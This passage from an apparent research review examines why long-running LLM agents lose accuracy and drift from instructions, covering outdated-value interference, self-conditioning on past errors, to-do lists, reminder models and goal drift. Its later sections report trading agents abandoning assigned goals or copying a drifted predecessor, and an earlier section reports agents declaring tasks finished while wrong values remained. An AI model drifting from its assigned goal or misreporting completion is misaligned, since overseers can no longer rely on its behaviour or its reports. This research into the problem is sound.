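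GPT-6 Astra's eight-needle scores indicate that the strongest models can now distinguish a passage from close lookalikes when the question specifies what to find. Agents face a less controlled version of this problem, because much of the text around a fact comes from their own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied search agents built on GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. The agents gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before their context windows were full, and did so more often as failed searches accumulated. Telling them to continue had limited effect. Hard questions also lead to more failed searches, so some of this pattern may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the context.

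### Coherent and shuffled text

Hong and colleagues expected a hidden sentence to stand out in a well-ordered essay, because it would interrupt the argument. To test this, they compared the original essays with versions with all the sentences shuffled. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, and the researchers do not explain why.

This result counts against the idea that a tidy context makes an agent reliable, but it is narrow because the shuffled material was irrelevant and the answer was always a single sentence that made sense by itself. Shuffling an agent's history would destroy the order that shows which version of a file is current and whether a test failed before or after a fix. The experiment does undermine the assumption that an arrangement helps a model because it would help a human reader. There seems to be no benefit in making unneeded text coherent, and a harness would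 do better to leave it out.

The order of whole documents also matters, but its effect varies by model. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) tested models on the same documents in two orders, either ranked by a search system or random. Gemma-3 and the long-context versions of Qwen2.5 did better with the ranked order, and their advantage grew as contexts got longer. Other models improved inconsistently or did worse with the ranked order.

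### Outdated values

In psychology, proactive interference means that older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the idea to language models. They gave each model a stream of updates to several keys and asked for the latest value of each. A small example has three keys with four values each:

| Key | First value | Second value | Third value | Last value (correct) |
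|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover | plunger | ruler | hammer |
| Landform | moraine | plain | valley | dune |

The stream mixes the keys, beginning with Braque, hook remover, Pollock and moraine, and ending with valley, hammer and dune. A model that answers "Basquiat" for visual art has found the right key but given an overwritten value. The real tests had 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Accuracy fell more slowly for larger models, but a larger context window made no significant difference.

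To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys and scored below 5% with 46. Length therefore isn't the only limit, but this test varied the number of answers rather than the number of outdated values. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner control, comparing prompts of equal length with and without overwritten values. GPT-4o made errors after 64 old values but none on the matched prompts that had no old values. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

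*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse. Such errors are hard to notice from outside, because over 97% of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty. Wang and Sun found that telling a model to forget the old values barely helped, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting an invented question and answer about the values so far, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. An agent can rarely use this method, because it may still need the earlier material.

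The better models now handle simple overwriting well. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an outdated one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 purchasing and scheduling tasks with changing requirements. When given the full history, each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the failures were invalid or missing answers, not outdated choices.

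Newer models did fail when each value depended on the ones before it. In one test, a log of 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, and some operations had no effect because they were cancelled or belonged to a test environment. The model had to name the item in one slot at the end of the log without running code.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Full log | List of current contents only |
|---|---|---|
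| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 40 |

In nine of Opus's failures, the response reached the output limit. Guo and colleagues treat the wrong answers as further cases of interference from old values, since each named an earlier occupant of the slot. But with 16 items circulating through so many moves, almost any wrong answer would name an earlier occupant. In one published response, Opus traced an item correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next, which looks more like small errors compounding than like interference. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) likewise found that inserted text disrupted a running count much more than it disrupted the handling of the current input.

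A model is much more reliable when it reads a current value than when it reconstructs one. In a small pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to four correct answers out of four when the log included an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. The shop agent can get the same benefit by reopening a file before editing it, instead of working out its contents from the edits so far.

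### Distance between facts that belong together

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a test whose tasks each need about ten pieces of information. The model has to find matching rows in a table, write code from documentation, or pick out relevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers held the length at roughly 32,000 tokens and varied the spacing between the ten pieces in 16 steps, from side by side to evenly spread across the whole context. They also randomized where the first piece appeared, so that position would not explain the results.

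On the coding task, performance varied by 20% to 30% depending on the spacing. On the two search tasks, it dropped sharply as the pieces first moved apart and then declined more slowly. Increasing Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters removed most of its weakness with information in the middle of the context, but even the 72-billion version remained sensitive to spacing. The early drop suggests that distance is only part of the problem. The model can find ten adjacent rows once and copy them as a block, but it has to find even slightly separated rows one by one.

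The nine models in that study, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are long out of date, but Arjmandi's results offer weak evidence that the difficulty persists. Some BABILong questions need one fact, and others need two, such as who picked up the football and where that person went next. Opus 4.7 answered nearly all the one-fact questions correctly, with or without 32,000 tokens of filler. On two-fact questions it scored 90% without filler and 40% with 32,000 tokens. Cutting that context to a quarter of its length did not help; the score was 35%. Each figure is based on only 20 questions, and the filler increased the total length as well as the distance between the facts.

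Guo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect with logs of 1,024 lines, in which some operations took effect only when a much later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly. It answered 16 of 17 when the logs kept the same operations in the same places but every line stated its effect where it happened. The difference could still be chance (p = 0.22). Agents often encounter delayed confirmation, for example when a user approves at step 200 a change that the agent proposed at step 40. A harness could restate the change next to the approval, adding only a few tokens.

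### Headings, tags and file formats

Developers often put an agent's context into headings, XML tags, JSON or tables. The largest controlled test of such formatting on agents is *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026). The agents had to answer questions by writing database queries, using files that described the database's structure. McMillan presented the same structure in four formats to 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, a format based on indentation, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or a compact format called TOON. The differences were not statistically significant.

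Individual models varied more. The gap between the best and worst format was at most 5.4 points for the three strongest models, 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. McMillan ran each combination only once, so some of these gaps may be noise. Token use differed more clearly. Agents used 60% more tokens with Markdown than with YAML, mainly because each search result returned more text. The TOON files were about a quarter smaller than the YAML ones, but agents used 38% more tokens with them, partly because the format was unfamiliar to some models, which searched for the wrong patterns.

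Results are similar for tasks that don't involve agents. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) had ten models check medical reviews against a reporting checklist. Average accuracy was between 78.7% and 79.7% when the checklist was provided in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text, and 45.2% without the checklist. In *PromptResponse* (2026), writing coding prompts in JSON and YAML made a model's outputs more similar from one run to the next, though not necessarily more accurate.

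There is little evidence on markup in long agent histories. These studies tested reference files, checklists and single prompts, not hundreds of steps of accumulated actions and results. The closest thing to a test of grouping by topic is a variant of Wang and Sun's experiment that put all the updates to one key together instead of mixing them with the others. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed by model, then fell abruptly to nearly zero. Grouping a history by file might therefore help an agent for a while, but if the same pattern held, it would stop working with little warning.

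## The agent's own record of its progress: past errors, scratchpads and to-do lists

Agents write much of their own context. By step 500, the shop agent's own reasoning and commands make up about a fifth of what the model reads, and most of the rest is output from those commands. Some of this record will be wrong. If the agent misread a test result at step 40, or noted that a file was finished when it wasn't, the mistake is still in the context at step 400 unless the harness has removed it.

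### How earlier errors lead to later ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors. The prompt included a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated its own previous sum, so an error at one turn didn't count against it at later turns. For example, if crane is −30, apple is 12 and table is 45, the correct sums are −30, −18 and 27. If a model wrongly writes −28 at the second turn, the researchers still accept 17 at the third, because −28 + 45 = 17.

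The models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so the rate must have risen during the task.

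The context gets longer with each turn, and it also collects errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with answers of their own, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that the length of the context lowers accuracy. It fell further as they planted more errors. This second effect is called self-conditioning, which means that a model errs more when its own earlier errors are in its context. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

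A likely reason is that models learn in training to produce probable continuations of a text, and a column of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a format from a few examples in its prompt.

The evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do that part of the task, and the annotations can't rule this out.

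### What reasoning before answering changes

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers rather than probable continuations. The other is that the history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The researchers also saw that it did not refer back to its old answers.

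Other remedies helped less or were harder to apply. Telling models to recheck their running sum helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked well, but that remedy suits a running sum, which depends only on the last answer and the new word. The shop agent can't discard its early steps as freely.

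Reasoning protects a model less fully from past errors when the model has to read the faulty work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows results for 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

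| Accuracy | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Most of the open models still did worse when the prompt explicitly stated that the earlier solution was wrong. In a number puzzle that let researchers compare the structure of solutions, the models' new answers resembled the wrong ones they had just read. GPT-OSS-20B got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own answer, but taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved its results.

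The two studies' results probably differ because the models could easily ignore the old sums but had to examine the faulty solutions. An agent fixing its own code is closer to the second case. These were single problems, however, and on the four mathematics sets GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never lost much more than 6 points. The effect may be even smaller in models from late 2026.

### Correcting the record

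Deleting errors from an agent's history may prevent further errors, but it also removes the useful information in the error messages. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, but it warns that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that agents benefit from having an earlier recovery in their history. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run and found that, after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. However, the agents may already have been good at handling that type of error before the first recovery.

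Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran a more direct test. In one of their benchmarks, agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, and saved the history and the grid. They then edited the history in different ways but left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored the next few squares that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the wrong value.

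| History given to the model | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. This may be partly because a model is less likely to return to a square recorded as done. That can't fully explain the result, because most of the harm fell on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why. The shop agent would face the same risk if a tidied history recorded `checkout.py` as converted while the file still called the old library.

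Their second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and varied the real state as well as the record. After an agent wrote to a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change, and independently made the history report either success or failure.

| Tasks completed | Change undone | Change kept |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| History reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

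The models did better in both cases when the record was true. A false report of failure can cause duplicates. On tasks where the original step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. The study also tested six other models, for a total of eight. Six of the eight showed the pattern clearly by the study's main standard, and of the other two, only GPT-4o-mini also failed a looser standard.

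The helpful note would be hard for a harness to produce, because the harness would need the correct value. A note that identified the wrong value without replacing it had no clear effect. The note also came as a message from the user, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action, and models may give more weight to user messages. Even so, the results are a reason to check the files or database a history describes before tidying it. Mismatches between the history and the actual state also arise without any editing. In the runs that supplied the grid experiment, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as entered.

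### A count kept over 400 steps

Agents also have to keep some values correct from step to step, such as a count of the files they have converted. Thomas Serval calls such a value carried state, and in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* he measured it separately from other parts of a long task.

The model, Qwen3-8B, received the rules of a ledger once, followed by 400 records in separate messages. Each record had a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. For each one, the model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers, and the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate. Repeated codes came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original. The model answered without reasoning first, and its answers, right or wrong, stayed in the history. Serval ran the main test 20 times on each of two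 machines.

On the first machine, the chance per step of a first error in recognizing duplicates (the hazard) rose from 0.0019 before step 200 to 0.011 after it. At those rates, about 68% of runs would complete the first 200 steps without such an error, and 11% of those would complete the next 200 without one.

The model did not get worse at recognizing codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps. It missed 7 of 120 such repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Many of the late errors involved repeats at longer distances, which could only occur later in the run. The model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300. It also began to mistake new codes for old ones, doing so once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. This resembles the interference from outdated values in other experiments. Self-conditioning may have contributed, but the error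 rate also rose among steps with no earlier error of any kind. That comparison includes only five late errors per machine.

The count itself was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. It was much easier to keep than the running sum in the dictionary task, because the model only had to add one to the number in its previous reply. Serval then inserted extra text before each record. This text did not stay in the history, so at step 100 the irrelevant block made the prompt only about 14% longer. The table gives the results from the second machine.

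| Text inserted before each record | Runs with a counting error | Hazard for recognizing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.0039 |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 0.0048 |
| List of the codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.0019 |
| The rules | 6 of 8 | 0.14 |

The irrelevant text had no clear effect on copying the code or adding the two numbers. The list of earlier codes helped the model recognize duplicates but disrupted its count, typically by about step 18. A list of invented codes in the same format disrupted the count about as often, so the relevance of the text may not matter much.

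Repeating the rules before each record to keep a model on track may cause other mistakes. In all eight runs with the repetition, the model made a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 steps, which happened in none of the runs without it. Serval repeated the rules in only eight runs on this machine and four on the other, and doesn't explain the effect. Still, a developer who plans to repeat the ban on `billing/` before every step should test what else that changes.

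In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's past replies so that the count was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval then tested such reminders over 200 steps, keeping the irrelevant text before each record.

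| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| The exact count, before every record | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The exact count, once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

After a single reminder, the model stayed correct to the end in four of the 15 runs that had gone wrong. In five others, the reminder had no visible effect. The wrong numbers in the model's own replies apparently influenced it more than the one correct number in the reminder.

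These results come from one family of small models without reasoning, on an artificial task in French. Without any inserted text, the count failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, in none with the 8- and 14-billion versions, and in two with the 32-billion version. A current reasoning model would probably have no trouble counting to 400. The test program also supplied the correct number for the reminders, and a real harness needs some way to obtain one. For the shop agent, the harness can easily search the code for remaining calls to the old library and give the model the result, but it has no comparable way to check the agent's theory about a failing test.

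### From scratchpads to to-do lists

A scratchpad is working notes that a model writes into its own context. The name comes from a 2021 paper by Maxwell Nye and colleagues, who trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In long addition, for example, the model wrote down the digits and the carry at each stage. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a problem with many dependent steps may need more computation than a direct answer allows. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation and lets it read earlier results instead of working them out again.

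In the dictionary task, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the final sum directly. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

Reasoning models now write such notes before most answers, but a harness may drop the reasoning after each step, as happened with Qwen3. The agent must then save any conclusions it needs later somewhere more lasting. Some harnesses offer a tool that only records a thought, and others offer a plan or to-do list that the model can update. To update the list, the model typically calls a tool with the whole list, marking each item as pending, in progress or done. An agent can also keep the list in a file.

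Harnesses differ in where they put the list afterwards. In *CP-Agent* (2025), a system that turns word problems into formal constraints, each version of the list stays in the history where the model wrote it. An agent that writes 40 versions then has 39 outdated ones in its context. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the current plan to each new input and does not store old versions in the history. This avoids the problem of outdated values and keeps the plan near the end of the context.

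### Whether restating the plan helps

Some developers argue that a to-do list works because rewriting it moves the goal back to the end of the context, where models are less likely to overlook it. The position experiments make this plausible. Testing it properly would require giving agents an identically worded list at the top of the context in some runs and at the end in others, but the available experiments vary more than the list's position.

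Fan and colleagues compared agents with and without the whole planning system, including the tool, its instructions and the plan shown at every step. The table gives results for 500 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified.

| | Solved without the plan | Solved with the plan | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
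| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the improvement for the smallest model was statistically significant. Without the plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with the plan. The two strongest models solved about as many issues with or without the plan, but their runs cost roughly 30% less with it, mostly because they did less checking after an edit. The plan seems to have kept the smallest model working and given the strongest ones a point at which to stop. Neither effect seems to come from reminding a model of a forgotten goal, although these tasks may be too short for strong models to lose track of one.

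*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing repetition by itself. The standard plan in their coding agent told the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. In one version, the harness repeated this plan every five steps. All four models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, solved more issues with the reminders. The researchers attribute this to the reminders keeping agents from wandering into unrelated directories. But only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, so the other three may have improved for a different reason. Each reminder also made the plan both more recent and more frequent in the context, so it is unclear which change helped, as in the experiments that repeated a maths problem at the end of the context.

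When the researchers left a stage, such as reproducing the bug, out of the agents' plan, the agents generally did worse than with no plan. DeepSeek-R1 did worse partly because it began to produce tool calls in the wrong format.

*CP-Agent* tested a to-do tool with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 hard problems. The agent succeeded in 45 of 60 runs with the tool and 52 of 60 without it. The difference could be chance, but the tool clearly didn't help much, and it used more tokens. *The Default Trap* (2026) suggests that agents can follow a plan at the start and still fail later for reasons the plan doesn't address. In its retail and airline tasks, the plan that researchers supplied changed the agent's first choice of what to look up by 82 to 100 percentage points. Changes in the success rate ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

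Together, these tests support giving a list to weaker models and, in coding, using one to reduce the cost of stronger ones. They don't show that the list works by changing where the goal appears in the context. For the shop agent, a list of 43 files would probably help wherever it appeared, because it records which files are finished. That benefit doesn't apply to a line about `billing/` at the bottom of the list, because the line states a rule, which the agent never finishes or ticks off.

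### Reminders chosen by a second model

A harness can try to bring up a fact when it is needed instead of repeating the same list at every step. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a second model monitor the agent. At every step, this memory model read the last eight messages, updated a store of facts and past attempts, and either wrote a short reminder for the agent's next step or did nothing. In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the records when it had them.

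The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory model. On 85 command-line tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. The researchers then compared several versions of the system on 278 simulated customer-service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms.

| Success rate | Average of the three areas | Average of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
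| No memory model | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Reminders when the memory model chose | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| The whole store shown at every step | 61.5% | 58.6% |
| Reminders without a store | 61.0% | 60.8% |

Selective reminders did better than showing the agent everything in the store, but the gap was only seven conversations out of 278, with one run of each, and could be due to chance. The evidence for staying silent is weaker still. Constant reminders scored slightly lower on the first average and slightly higher on the second. The first average gives the 50 airline conversations as much weight as the 114 in each of the other areas.

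Some of the improvement may also have come from a stronger model's help. Reminders without any store did nearly as well across all conversations, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a second opinion. When Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the memory model, the gains shrank to two of the 85 command-line tasks and seven of the 278 conversations. A weak memory model can even make results worse. In a separate set of command-line tasks, an untrained Qwen3.5-27B slightly lowered the average score of the larger Qwen model it was meant to help, and it became useful only after training.

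When Serval gave the exact count before every record, the model made no counting errors, but those reminders were always correct and contained the value the model needed. Wu and colleagues had a model decide what to recall, and they report that it sometimes stated a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern. Such a reminder could cause errors. For a known rule with a clear trigger, an ordinary program would be safer. The shop agent's harness could check whether a command is about to write to `billing/` and only then show the rule against it, or block the command.

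### Keeping the plan outside the model

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) goes further and gives control of the plan to ordinary code. Its system plays unfamiliar puzzle games. The model can only propose goals, theories and actions. The code decides which proposals to accept, stores the resulting plan, and supplies it when the model chooses an action. Arjmandi wanted to know which part of the system prevents goal drift.

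When Arjmandi removed the store that held the agent's plan, the measured rate of abandonment rose from 0% to 100% of the steps that the program could score. To score those steps, the program still compiled the plan that the full system would have adopted, but did not show it to the agent. Much of the result therefore follows from the setup, since an agent is unlikely to follow a detailed plan it has never seen. The comparison also covers only one game, with three runs of each version, and one of the runs without the store produced no plan to score.

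The agent completed no levels in 52 runs, with or without the stored plan, and the baselines completed none either. Arjmandi reports these results and does not claim that the store improves performance. An agent may follow its plan perfectly and still fail because the plan is bad.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) measured task success after removing similar information. Its harness condenses finished work into compact results and separately shows the agent its goals, constraints and unmet requirements. On 40 computer-use tasks from OSWorld 2.0, hiding the goals, constraints and unmet requirements lowered the average score for partial completion from 55.9% to 44.0%. The number of tasks completed in full fell only from nine to seven. The agent still saw what it had achieved and took about as many steps, but it had less information about what remained to be done.

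## Where instructions sit and how they lose force over a long task

An instruction can have less effect late in a task than at the start, even if it never leaves the context window. When a failing test at step 310 gives the shop agent a reason to go into `billing/`, the ban on doing so is still in its context word for word. A summary can delete a rule altogether, but that is a separate problem. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the weaker effect, which differ on when an agent is most likely to break its rules.

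One possible cause is dilution, in which an instruction's share of attention shrinks as other text accumulates. If dilution is the main cause, violations should increase with the amount of text, regardless of its content, and repeating the instruction near the end of the context should restore compliance.

Another possible explanation is that the agent imitates its own behaviour, of which the context holds hundreds of examples by step 310. If so, irrelevant text would do little harm, but each violation would make the next more likely, much as planted errors led to more errors in the dictionary task. Agents would also have trouble following an instruction to stop doing something they have done for a hundred steps.

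The agent may also follow later text that conflicts with the instruction. The shop agent might read an error message containing a suggested fix in `billing/`, or a comment in which a colleague asks for one. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over such text, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy. If conflicting text is the main cause of drift, agents should drift only when such text is present, and models that follow the hierarchy most closely should drift least.

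### Early evidence for dilution

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the classic statement of the dilution account in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other a joyful tone. They then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, and had a short program score the reply from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the reply was in French. Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their prompts within the eight rounds.

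To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they present, this share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly with every added token. The decline therefore seems to depend on the source of the added text as well as its length. If agents behave similarly, tool results may weaken a system prompt more than the agent's own reasoning does.

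The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that falling attention and drift occur together. They also tried making the model attend more to its prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is π, their method raises it to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its prompt better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell. Repeating the system prompt before user messages had a similar effect. When the two methods lowered the test score by about the same amount, extra attention worked better in early rounds and repetition worked better in later ones.

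Attention to the prompt therefore affects compliance, but this doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift, since extra attention helped from the beginning of the conversation. Dilution also doesn't easily explain why the chatbot under test gradually began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never seen. It could only have picked up the behaviour from the other chatbot's messages.

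### The pull of past behaviour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift in agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks served that goal, while others served a competing one, such as profit. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the assigned goal, from an undisturbed run to a test run. If the share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2.

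In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles over 30 steps that contained arguments for the competing goal but no orders to change course. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores were 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift. The goal was in the same place in both versions, so the improvement came from the wording.

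In a second setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini did badly after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained almost perfect after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

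To test dilution, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell. To test imitation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless examples.

Neither test is decisive. A repeated token is probably easier to ignore than ordinary text, so the first test may underestimate dilution. In the second test, an agent that copies the nonsense can't call its trading tools and gets the maximum drift score even if it hasn't adopted another goal. Agents that drifted more in the original setting also tended to drift more in this test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

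They also had models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Sonnet took over from GPT-4o mini, it made investments that conflicted with its goal, which it had never done in its own 240 runs. These differences were usually not significant either, but they suggested a more direct test of imitation.

### Drift inherited from another agent

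In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran that test on newer models in the same trading simulation. All of them held to their goal through 30 steps of pressure from emails and news, apart from minor fluctuations. When the models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) adopted its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held consistently to the goal.

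Another experiment repeated the goal switch, this time from low emissions to profit. In the basic version, each model completed both phases itself. In the pre-filled version, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and ten more steps, and the new model then had ten steps to make corrections.

| Length of first phase | Newer models that clearly drifted in the basic version | Newer models that consistently reached zero drift after the pre-filled history |
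|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| 32 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning, Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.1 |

Dilution can't easily explain the difference between the two versions, because the pre-filled histories were only about ten steps longer. It might explain why most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16, but so might imitation, because a longer first phase also contains more examples to copy.

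After the 32-step histories, most of the models still generally named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held, even though the system prompt told them to reallocate everything. In one run of the basic version, Qwen3-235B identified two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. Some apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. With the pre-filled history of pressure, GPT-5-mini avoided drift entirely only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing investments.

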